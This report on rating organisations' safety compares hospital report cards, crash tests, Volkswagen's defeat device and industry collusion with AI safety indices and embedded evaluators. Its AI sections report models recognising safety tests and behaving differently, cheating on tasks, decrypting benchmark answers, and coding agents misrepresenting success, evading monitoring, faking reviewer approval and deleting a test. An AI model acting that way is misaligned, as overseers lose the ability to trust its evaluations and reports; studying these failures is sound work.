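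Managers in the public group acted on the report even though they doubted it was fair. They rated its validity at 2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.6 among managers who had received private reports, and those at the worst-scoring hospitals were the most critical. INPO keeps its findings private partly to avoid this kind of defensiveness. In Wisconsin, though, the hospitals with the most critical managers also did the most in response to the report.

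The low-scoring hospitals expected the public report to hurt their image but not their share of patients. They were right about their share of patients, as the researchers examined 2,234 hospital stays among people insured through the Alliance and found no movement towards better hospitals or away from worse ones. Patients may have had little choice, because more than 85 percent of the area's doctors belonged to groups tied to a particular hospital. Publicity therefore seems to have worked by affecting hospitals' reputations, without a measurable loss of business.

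There is also no evidence that the ratings worked through hospital boards. Managers in all three groups rated board discussions as similarly important to their efforts to improve quality. They were asked about quality in general, so the survey may have missed boards that paid special attention to maternity care. But a medical director who reads in the newspaper that the maternity ward is among the worst in the region can act without instructions from the board.

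A second analysis of the two-year results is less favourable to publicity. When Hibbard and colleagues adjusted for hospitals' size and for how much their scores varied, the public and private groups both improved more than the group without a report, but did not differ from each other. The two analyses differed mainly because of one large hospital in the public group whose score got worse. Without it, the public group again improved most. But that hospital's decline is part of the evidence on public reports, and a poor reason for leaving it out. It is fairly safe to conclude that publication made low scorers act sooner, but less certain that it made hospitals as a whole improve more than private feedback did.

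The study also doesn't compare public ratings with INPO's kind of peer rating. A hospital in the private group learned its own results and could keep them to itself, whereas a nuclear chief executive hears a grade in front of every other chief executive. *QualityCounts* might have caused much of the same embarrassment without the newspaper if the hospitals' directors had met to compare their scores.

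No regulator issued *QualityCounts* or threatened to punish a bad score, so it is the best evidence here that a rating can change an organisation's behaviour without legal sanctions. But the Alliance had some power over the hospitals, because its members paid for many of their patients' care. It had also been pressing them to improve before the study began, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have made the hospitals more responsive. The 24 hospitals were not a random sample, although they resembled the others in size and earlier scores.

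The remedy probably mattered as well. Doctors and midwives already want to prevent haemorrhages, and hospitals can do so without turning patients away. The Commonwealth Fund reports that a later scheme in Wisconsin led to better results among physician groups in many areas, including cholesterol control and breast cancer screening. But the groups could not work on all the published measures at once and had to choose among them.

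### Paying executives for safety

A company could also tie its executives' pay to a rating, but none of these cases tests that. The Wisconsin researchers asked about incentives and rewards for improving quality, but hospitals in all three groups used them to a similar extent, so incentives cannot explain why the public group did more. Peach Bottom's executives eventually lost their jobs, a much harsher penalty than a reduced bonus, but this happened after the failure and could serve as a warning only to their successors.

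An invented example shows why the size of the incentive matters. Suppose a chief executive can earn a bonus of $1 million, of which $100,000 depends on a good safety grade and $900,000 on profit. A precaution would secure the grade but reduce the profit part by 15 percent. The executive would gain $100,000 and lose $135,000 by taking the precaution, and so would earn more by skipping it. If $200,000 depended on the grade and $800,000 on profit, the same precaution would gain the executive $200,000 and lose $120,000.

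The larger incentive works only if the executive cannot get the good grade by easier means, such as new paperwork or a more lenient way of counting accidents. Otherwise, the executive could collect the full $1 million without taking the precaution.

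## Whether firms improve their safety or only their score

A chief executive whose bonus depends on a safety grade can raise it by making the firm safer or by working out what the rater does not check and gaming the grade. Some of this gaming is fraud. More often, honest people put their effort where they expect a rater to look, and the score improves faster than safety does.

### The passenger's side of the car

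The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, crashes new cars and rates them from good to poor. In 2012 it added a test in which the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a barrier. This imitates clipping a tree or a pole, a crash that bypasses most of the structure that normally absorbs an impact. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles by 2016, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating.

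That year the institute crashed seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings at 40 miles per hour on the passenger's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating, with three others "acceptable", two "marginal", and the Toyota RAV4 "poor". The crash pushed the RAV4's structure 13 inches further into the cabin than the driver-side test had, and the door opened.

The RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue looked lopsided once engineers removed the bumper covers. Two other models looked the same on both sides, and only crash tests revealed that they held up much worse on the passenger's side. The manufacturers had probably used stronger or thicker metal only on the driver's side.

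The carmakers had still reduced a real danger, because every car has a driver. The institute had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models sooner. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014, and some manufacturers were slow to extend the protection to the passenger's side. The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018) reports that Ford reinforced the driver's side of its Escape for the 2017 model year but not the passenger's side. When the institute began rating the passenger's side, the Escape received a poor rating and had the worst structural damage in its group.

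An older IIHS test, which strikes 40 percent of the car's front, had not produced this gap. When the institute repeated it on the passenger's side of two models, including the RAV4, both did well. Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the study, attributed this to carmakers selling the same models in countries that drive on the left, where testers crash the other side. Only IIHS ran the newer test. Carmakers gain less from preparing for one rater's test when another rater tests something slightly different.

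### Patients whom surgeons turned away

In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient knows more about that patient's condition than the database records.

An invented example shows how a surgeon could use that knowledge. A surgeon has 100 patients who look equally ill in their records. Eighty have a 1 percent chance of dying after surgery. The other 20 have a 10 percent chance, and the surgeon can see that they are frailer. If the surgeon operates on all of them, an average of 2.8 die. If the surgeon turns away ten of the frail patients, an average of 1.8 of the remaining 90 die, and the published death rate falls from 2.8 to 2 percent. But if each of the ten has a 20 percent chance of dying without the operation,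 average deaths among all 100 patients rise from 2.8 to 3.8.

In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for this pattern by comparing elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states between 1987 and 1994. Among patients who had bypass surgery, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point after the report cards appeared. Earlier researchers had found similar falls and credited the cards with improving care.

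Dranove and colleagues also followed everyone hospitalized with a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon operated. Hospitals can choose their bypass patients, but they have little control over who arrives with a heart attack. In this wider group, deaths did not fall and may have risen slightly. Patients who had been in hospital the year before did worst. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points relative to healthier patients, from a base of 9.4 percent. The extra bypass operations all went to healthier patients.

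In a survey the study cites, 63 percent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier patients. Very ill patients also had fewer angioplasties, a less invasive way to open blocked arteries, although the cards did not cover angioplasty. Hospitals may have become more cautious about every risky procedure.

The cards did some good, because the sickest heart-attack patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. The data cover at most four years after publication, which is too short for weak surgeons to retrain or leave the field. The evidence is therefore strong that the published death rate was misleading, but weaker that report cards do harm in the long run.

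Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on all patients with an illness, rather than only those who have an operation, so that hospitals can't improve their scores by turning patients away. California and Wisconsin already published death rates by illness, and the study found no robust sign that hospitals there had avoided sick patients. This is only mildly encouraging, because those states used cruder data and their report cards may have had little influence.

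### Software that recognised the test

On September 18, 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in about 482,000 diesel cars that could detect an official emissions test. According to the agency's notice, the software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Nobody steers during a laboratory test, because the car runs on rollers. When the readings matched a test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. It cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

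Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the problem by fitting cars with measuring equipment and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen that passed in the laboratory emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road, which more laboratory tests of the same kind would not have revealed.

The small SUVs protected drivers both in tests and in real crashes, so their good ratings were accurate about what they measured. Volkswagen's cars had low emissions only during tests, so a pass was no evidence of low emissions on the road.

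### Counting falls instead of explosions

On March 23, 2005, contract workers at BP's refinery in Texas City returned to their trailers from a lunch celebrating their excellent injury record. Shortly afterwards, an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. Insurance Journal reports that investigators from the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that studies industrial accidents, saw an "eerie resemblance" between this accident and the Deepwater Horizon blowout five years later. Company executives had flown to the rig on the day of the blowout, partly to praise the crew for having no injuries that led to lost work time.

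Without any cheating, a firm that concentrates on its injury rate may really prevent injuries and still neglect the danger of an explosion that could kill dozens of people at once. Minor injuries are common enough for managers to discuss the figure every month, while explosions are so rare that a refinery with failing valves can go years without one. The two also require different precautions. Boots and handrails prevent minor injuries but do not stop gas from leaking out of a pipe.

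In 2004 the rig's operator, Transocean, assessed the major hazards on board and produced 27 recommendations, almost all about personal safety and none about blowouts. BP and Transocean had won 15 safety awards, and BP was a finalist for another from the federal agency that oversaw offshore drilling. The agency chose its candidates largely on personal-safety figures. After the accident Transocean gave itself a score of zero for injuries, but its top managers could still collect safety bonuses under a second measure, which rated how severe incidents could have been.

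The Chemical Safety Board recommended tracking earlier signs of a major accident, such as whether crews test critical equipment on time and how fast they respond when oil or gas enters a well. The Deepwater Horizon's crew had been slow to respond to such an influx a little over a month before the blowout. Tracking response times would have recorded that delay, which did not change the injury rate.

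### How a ranking reorganises an institution

*Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, also explains why a ranking's influence spreads so far, describing two ways that measuring a law school changes it.

The *U.S. News* ranking of law schools was partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. It relied heavily on a survey of schools' reputations among academics, lawyers and judges. Few of them knew much about most of the schools, so a school's previous rank influenced the opinions that determined part of its next rank. The ranking also turned different qualities into a single number, which is called commensuration. A school that trained local lawyers cheaply and a school that trained scholars had different aims, but the ranking made one look like a worse version of the other.

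Schools then moved money and staff towards whatever the ranking counted. They shifted scholarships towards applicants with high test scores. Some admitted applicants with lower scores as part-time students, whose results *U.S. News* did not count at the time. Some gave their own graduates temporary jobs to raise the employment rate. Careers advisers traced graduates for the ranking in time they could have spent helping students find work.

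Much of this was within the rules, and each step could look sensible to the person taking it, so it is harder to stop than Volkswagen's fraud. Once an organisation has hired people to manage a number and promoted those who improve it, few of its managers have any reason to ask whether it is the right number. Managers at BP's refinery could have come to focus on injuries without ever deciding to ignore explosions.

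### When a better score meant fewer deaths

Crash tests are also the best evidence that a rising score can reflect real safety. IIHS estimates that the driver of a vehicle rated good in its older frontal test is 46 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than the driver of one rated poor. Institute researchers Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund reported in 2011 that, when another vehicle hit the driver's side, the driver was 70 percent less likely to die in a vehicle rated good in the original side test than in one rated poor, after adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. The institute was assessing its own tests. Careful drivers may also prefer well-rated cars, but careful driving explains much less about who survives a crash than about who has one.

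These tests worked because they reproduced the kind of crash that kills people. A carmaker could hardly keep the barrier out of the dummy's space without also protecting a real driver in a similar crash. The institute could also add tests when it found a gap. It began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and in a later round five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*.

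### Three things to rate at an AI company

Raters of AI companies can examine the companies' documents, their practices or how their models behave. Company-wide indices mostly combine documents and practices, while newer model-level indices test the models directly.

| What the rater examines | How an outsider can check it | How the mark could rise without less danger |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, such as the policy that says which dangers a company tests for | Read what the company publishes | The company writes a better policy and does not follow it |
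| Practices, such as whether it delays a release after a bad test result | Question staff, see internal records or trust the company's answers | The company prepares for the questions |
| Model behaviour | Run tests on the model | The developer trains the model on similar tests, or the model recognises them |

A good score in one category is weak evidence about the others. Raters learn little about whether a developer would postpone a profitable release from seeing its model refuse to help make a bomb, and a developer with a well-written policy can still have a model that deletes a customer's files. Outside auditors of Responsible Care made a similar mistake when they checked chemical companies' management systems but not their emissions.

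A large advantage of testing the model is that a rater can often buy access like any other customer. The developer then cannot prepare a special version, just as a carmaker cannot when a tester buys the car from a dealer.

### What the model indices measure

The index that Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026, combines five sets of tests. Four are public, and the benchmarking firm wrote the fifth to check whether models still refuse when users try common tricks for getting round refusals. The tests pair harmful requests with harmless ones about the same kind of harm. A model's score is a weighted average of how often it refuses the harmful requests and how often it answers the harmless ones, with refusals counting more. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get the top score.

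The index covers harms that almost everybody condemns, such as help with weapons that could cause mass casualties. Artificial Analysis deliberately left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where the right answer depends on context. It lists deception, flattery of users and malicious use of software tools as areas for later versions.

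The omissions matter because Artificial Analysis introduces its index by pointing to incidents in which models caused harm while persistently pursuing a goal. Those models failed while working on a task, but the index measures how models respond to harmful requests. A company choosing an AI agent to run its servers could pick the top scorer and still know little about whether it will cheat or break something. This is close to the mistake at Texas City, although Artificial Analysis says that this version of the index is a starting point.

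Scores within the index also need to be compared with care, because a proprietary model's score can reflect its developer's defences as well as the model itself. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but it runs open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own machines without separate safety filters. This is reasonable, since an attacker who downloads a model can leave the filters off.

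Developers can easily train for a test when its questions are public. One component of the index adapts FORTRESS, a set of 1,010 adversarial prompts, 500 of which Scale Labs has published. A developer could train on those 500 deliberately, or by accident because they had spread across the web. Anyone with access to the full set could check for this by comparing a model's scores on the published and unpublished prompts.

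Gray Swan, an AI security company, keeps its questions private. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks, reports on 78 models, and covers agents as well as refusals. One benchmark gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts how often they cheat to complete them. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8 percent of runs. A cheating rate is closer to what a company that uses agents needs to know.

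An index can also stop distinguishing between models. In EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, which grades models from A to D, every model from second to sixteenth place has a B, with overall scores between 65 and 79. Several have a perfect 100 on one component, so their developers gain nothing in the ranking from further work on it. The older IIHS frontal test had the same problem by 2016, when every vehicle rated for over four years had earned a good rating.

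### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can learn to detect a test during training without anybody intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do this. In March 2026 OpenAI reported an example from training its o3 model to solve hard problems, before any safety training. On tests of whether the model would misbehave, its written reasoning identified the situation as such a test in 2 percent of cases at first and 20.6 percent later. The company had not trained it on tests of that kind. Earlier experiments had established that this recognition changed how often the model misbehaved.

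Later results from o3 show how hard it is to interpret an improved score. One test gave the model a strong reason to falsify a log. Between the version before safety training and the released model, the falsification rate fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent, and the rate of reasoning about how somebody might be grading or monitoring the model fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. A rater who saw only the falsification rate would have recorded a large improvement, but the researchers could not yet say whether the model had become honest or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

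*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's figures on a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity in simulated situations. They found that in 43 percent of the transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and this had influenced a substantive choice, compared with 32 percent for the earlier Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic reports almost nothing about how the choices changed, so a reader cannot tell whether the safety results are too flattering, too harsh or about right.

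A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an artificial situation with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent after the author added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the cheating rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The author did the work in a couple of days, picked the most telling change to test and calls the result tentative. Still, Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in a real coding benchmark, which suggests that its cheating rate on obvious traps is low partly because it recognises them.

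Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI. The models were working on long tasks and had to respond properly to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did so less often in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose substantially raised its success rate, and telling it a false purpose lowered the rate.

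This may explain the result for Fable 5.2. The added line revealed both that the model was being tested and that the test measured behaviour. A model can behave better than usual if it guesses a test's purpose correctly, and worse if it guesses wrongly. Because the size and direction of this error differ between models, a rater cannot correct for recognition by taking a few points off every model's score. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found the ability to recognise tests in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

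BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some cases Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking, then found and decrypted the answers. Its answers were correct, but they were not evidence of the search skill the test was meant to measure.

### Tests that resemble ordinary use

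West Virginia's researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars in ordinary driving. OpenAI has tried something similar for language models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. An unreleased OpenAI model writes the next reply, and an automated grader counts the misbehaviour. This count is the forecast, which the researchers check after the release by repeating the count on real conversations. The simulated conversations contain few clues that they are tests, and the model treated them as possible tests about as rarely as it did conversations in ordinary use.

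This method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the frequency of a kind of prohibited content changed by at least half between releases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had tripped up earlier models, was right in 7, about the same as chance. A better score on those prompts was therefore almost no guide to whether real users would see less misbehaviour, which is a problem for ratings built on difficult prompts.

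The new method has serious limits too. Overall, it was no more accurate than assuming that each new model would misbehave as often as the last. It forecast that GPT-5.4 would commit one type of cheating 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. It also covers only single replies in consumer chats and leaves out business use and coding agents, where mistakes may do more damage. Outside raters do not have OpenAI's conversations, though Williams and colleagues found that a public collection of chats gave weaker but still useful forecasts.

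Another remedy is to change the test. Besides adding the passenger's side, IIHS replaced its original side test with a harder one. According to IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test*, it published both ratings for a time and kept the old one as the award requirement until 2023. This gave carmakers advance notice and let buyers keep comparing models. An AI rater has less time to phase in a new test because developers replace their models within months.

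Developers can build new tests from real accidents. OpenAI paused internal use of a model that worked on long tasks after incidents with it, and built tests from the failures. OpenAI says that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. But its researchers had warned in March that repeatedly turning detected misbehaviour into tests and training models to pass them might favour models that reason about how to avoid detection. Both could be true, since the tests may remove most ordinary failures while leaving the ones that are hardest to notice. A developer can reduce that danger by keeping some tests out of training.

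### Counting what goes wrong in use

A rater could avoid artificial tests by counting real harm. This works for harms that happen often, such as food poisoning or car crashes, but it fails for rare catastrophes. Suppose one company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, and another has a 1 in 100 chance. After ten years, the first has a 99 percent chance of a clean record, and the second has a 90 percent chance. Their records would probably look identical, even though the second company is ten times as likely to cause a disaster each year.

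Smaller failures that could lead to a disaster are easier to count. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the nonprofit Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2 percent of sessions and evaded monitoring in about the same share. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. One deleted a test it could not convert, then announced that it had converted the set of tests. Like the crew's slow response on the Deepwater Horizon, such failures do little damage on most days but reveal whether a safeguard works.

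The sessions came from a public collection and from Transluce's own use, so the rates may not hold for other users. A company that had to publish such a rate could also improve it by avoiding difficult customers or leaving out the riskiest uses, much as New York's surgeons improved theirs. Counting every session of a given type would make this harder, just as counting every heart-attack patient does.

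### Assessors inside the company

Some questions can only be answered from inside the company, such as whether managers ignored a warning or trained a model on the tests it would later face. Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now had much the same access as the company's own staff. METR has six people there, with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can demand that METR remove certain sensitive findings, but Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto publication.

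METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

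American nuclear operators rejected a comparable compromise in 1985, when a review proposed naming the best and worst plants without publishing the inspectors' findings. METR's arrangement gives the public more information than INPO does, but it is less secure because Anthropic set it up voluntarily.

The blogger SE Gyges made that objection a month before the access began, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant in that position would have to decline the audit.

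Close ties do not necessarily make an inspection useless. INPO borrows a third of each team from other utilities, and its inspectors can still be severe. But an insurer and a federal regulator back INPO, and both would soon respond if a plant sent its inspectors away. METR's only leverage is what it can publish. This gives it some power, because Anthropic would find it embarrassing to expel an assessor it had invited so publicly, but that embarrassment would be least likely to deter the company when it had the most to hide.

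In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. The risk of an agreed scope is that a company can improve what it knows an assessor will examine and leave the rest, as IIHS found some carmakers had done with passenger-side protection. Using four assessors with different interests should help, unless their scopes all leave out the same thing.

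None of this yet produces a rating for comparing companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. That would build expertise, but it would also give Accenture a large stake in a good relationship with the company it evaluates. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is in the best position to make a first comparison, if both companies let it see the same kinds of evidence and publish the same measures.

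## Whether competitors weaken the standard together

A relative ranking, such as a comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI, does not show whether all the firms in it have become less careful, and competitors can exploit this. If all the firms in an industry cut their safety testing by a third, none of them falls in the ranking and all of them save money. They can do this without deceiving the rater, as long as each firm trusts the others to stick to the same cut.

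Firms do not always want a weaker standard. In the two-firm example, both earned more when both were careful than when both were fast, so any agreement between them would have been to be careful. Nuclear operators were in much the same position after Three Mile Island. Firms are most tempted to weaken a standard when precautions cost them money and most of the harm falls on other people, as with car exhaust.

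### Judging firms by their rivals' results

A regional water company has no competitors, so it has little reason to keep its costs down, especially if a regulator lets it charge enough to cover them. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed tying the price each company receives to the costs of identical companies elsewhere. A company keeps the difference if it cuts its costs below theirs, and loses money if it lets its costs rise above them. This makes companies compete even though they serve different markets. Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, pays hospitals in a very similar way.

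Shleifer also warned that companies could defeat the scheme by colluding, because the yardstick rises if they all let their costs rise. *Collusion under Yardstick Competition* (Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues, 2004) tested how easily this happens. The experiment put students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands into 29 pairs, and each student ran an imaginary monopoly for 50 rounds. In each round they chose a cost from 0 to 25 and then a price, up to a cap. Higher costs brought the student a personal benefit, up to a point, to reflect the effort it takes to keep costs low.

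For 16 pairs, each firm's cap was its rival's cost. For the other 13, both firms' cap was the average of their two costs. In theory the first rule is better, because a firm cannot raise its own cap by being wasteful. If each firm pursued only its own profit, both would choose a cost of 4, the best level for society, under the first rule and about 13 under the averaging rule. Under either rule, though, the two firms earn the most together if both choose 20.

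| | Cap is the rival's cost | Cap is the average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Points for each firm if both compete | 144 | 353 |
| Points for each firm if both collude | 400 | 400 |
| Points for a firm that betrays a colluding rival | 544 | 441 |
| Predicted benefit to society if both compete, as a share of the maximum | 100% | 91% |
| Actual benefit to society in the experiment | 76% | 88% |

The harsher rule was better in theory but did worse in practice. Competition under it was so intense that colluding gained each firm 256 points a round, compared with 47 under the averaging rule. Betraying a partner was also more tempting, but firms stood to lose far more if competition then resumed. Under the harsher rule, 56 percent of pairs colluded perfectly in more than half of the rounds, while fewer than 20 percent did so under the averaging rule.

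The students managed this by reacting to each other's choices. Under the harsher rule, the student with the lower cost raised it in the next round 58 percent of the time, and the student with the higher cost lowered it 43 percent of the time. Potters and colleagues suggest that the harsher rule may also have made it easier to recognise an offer to cooperate, because a firm that raised its own cost had no effect on its own cap and only helped its rival.

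The result comes from students choosing costs, which is very different from companies choosing safeguards, and a safety rater does not set firms' prices. But it suggests that raising the stakes of a ranking could backfire, because the more firms lose by competing for rank, the more they gain if they all stop.

Rating more companies may not help. In the model in *Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition* (2017), adding firms of equal size can make collusion easier when all of them face the same yardstick, and a laboratory experiment suggested an even stronger effect. Potters and colleagues suggest this may be because each firm has less influence on the average as the number of firms grows, which makes the averaging rule more like the harsher one. A more promising remedy is for the regulator to reward the firm that tells the truth, which makes collusion harder to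 sustain in the model in Chong and Huet's *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (2006).

### Carmakers and cleaner exhaust

By the late 1960s, car exhaust caused about 60 percent of American air pollution, and the federal government was encouraging carmakers to work together to reduce it. In early 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of working together to slow the reduction.

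TIME's *Autos* describes the main example, a device that fed unburned petrol from the crankcase back into the engine. General Motors had developed it, and it cost the customer only $5 to $10. The carmakers fitted it to all their cars from the 1963 models onwards, but the Justice Department said they could have done so a year earlier and had agreed to wait. The department also accused executives of falsely claiming that putting new exhaust controls on every 1966 model was "technologically impossible". The carmakers did install them that year, but the department said they did so only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices. The carmakers denied everything, and Chrysler said the charges would discourage the joint work the government claimed to want.

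The best-known American example of competitors colluding to weaken a standard is still an allegation. A grand jury spent 18 months on the case without issuing an indictment. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970) records that the government and the carmakers then negotiated for eight months and settled in October 1969. The companies promised not to conspire, but they refused to sign anything that admitted liability, because states and cities hoped to use an admission to claim triple damages. According to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, plaintiffs in later lawsuits conceded that their case did not involve proof of any specific delay.

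The evidence in the European case is much stronger. From June 2009 to October 2014, engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss a system that sprays a fluid called AdBlue into diesel exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. European law set a minimum standard for these emissions, and the carmakers had the technology to do better. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* explains that they decided at these meetings not to compete on cleaning exhaust beyond the minimum.

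The carmakers did this by agreeing on the size of the AdBlue tank and the distance a car should travel between refills. If, to use invented figures, a 16-litre tank has to last 16,000 kilometres, the car can use only one litre per 1,000 kilometres, even if a larger dose would clean the exhaust better. The carmakers also shared an understanding of average AdBlue consumption, so each knew that its rivals would not sell a much cleaner car. This was a different offence from Volkswagen's use of test-detecting software, because carmakers that agree to do only what the law requires can still make cars that pass emissions tests honestly.

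Daimler revealed the agreement to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law. Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel* calls the decision of July 2021 the Commission's first finding that limiting technical development can amount to a cartel. All the companies admitted taking part. The fines came to €875 million, according to IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021), but Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) reports that Volkswagen was fined about €500 million and BMW about €375 million. Daimler's exemption is an example of the reward for truth-telling in Chong and Huet's model, and is probably the best explanation for why the European authorities had a confession while the American authorities had only an accusation.

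### An industry that writes its own rules

The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobbyist, influenced offshore safety openly by writing technical standards, which the Interior Department had long turned into federal regulations. Industry officials told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon disaster that these standards had become weaker. *Changing Business as Usual* quotes one who said that they increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every company could already reach, instead of the industry's best practice.

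Competitors can weaken a standard together without conspiring. A body that works by consensus has trouble adopting a rule that its least careful members reject, so those members can hold the standard down by objecting. When regulators copy the result into law, the legal minimum becomes whatever the industry was willing to accept. Cementing the well and testing under pressure whether it was sealed both mattered in the Deepwater Horizon blowout, but federal rules at the time contained no meaningful requirements for cementing and none for that basic test.

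The institute also led the opposition to a rule that would have made each company show that it had a complete system for managing safety and environmental risks. Many companies operating in the Gulf of Mexico already worked this way in the North Sea and Canada. The institute had published its own guide to such systems in 1993, so it seems to have objected more to the requirement than to the systems themselves. The government did not announce a mandatory rule until September 2010, five months after the blowout and almost two decades after Britain had adopted a similar approach. The new rule incorporated the institute's 1993 guide.

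The evidence, which comes from insiders' statements and the institute's public lobbying, shows a conflict of interest that had much the same effect as an agreement to keep wells dangerous, but it doesn't show that companies made such an agreement. The commission gives another example. Electric utilities that opposed federal rules on coal ash adopted their own voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency backed away from regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash.

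### The retreat from promises to pause

AI companies write their own safety standards too, called frontier safety frameworks. These are published policies on which dangers a company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Twelve companies published one after a summit in Seoul in 2024. Some of the companies promised to stop developing or releasing a model if they could not make it safe enough.

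The Future of Life Institute found that by June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. Some of them cited competitor-contingent conditions, which let a company relax a safety commitment if its rivals do not keep a similar one.

The wording differs by company. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the policies line by line for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Even before version 3, its policy said it might lower its safeguards if rivals lacked equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Version 3 removed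 the commitment to pause unilaterally.

Google DeepMind added its clause in version 3.0 of its framework, so the company may now justify releasing a model by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models. The same revision made other terms vaguer. Version 2.0 defined one danger threshold partly by an example, AI that doubles the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell who is supposed to object.

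Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable somebody to carry out a dangerous scenario, so a model that offers the same help as a rival's might not reach it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's leaders also make the final decision on whether to accept any remaining risk.

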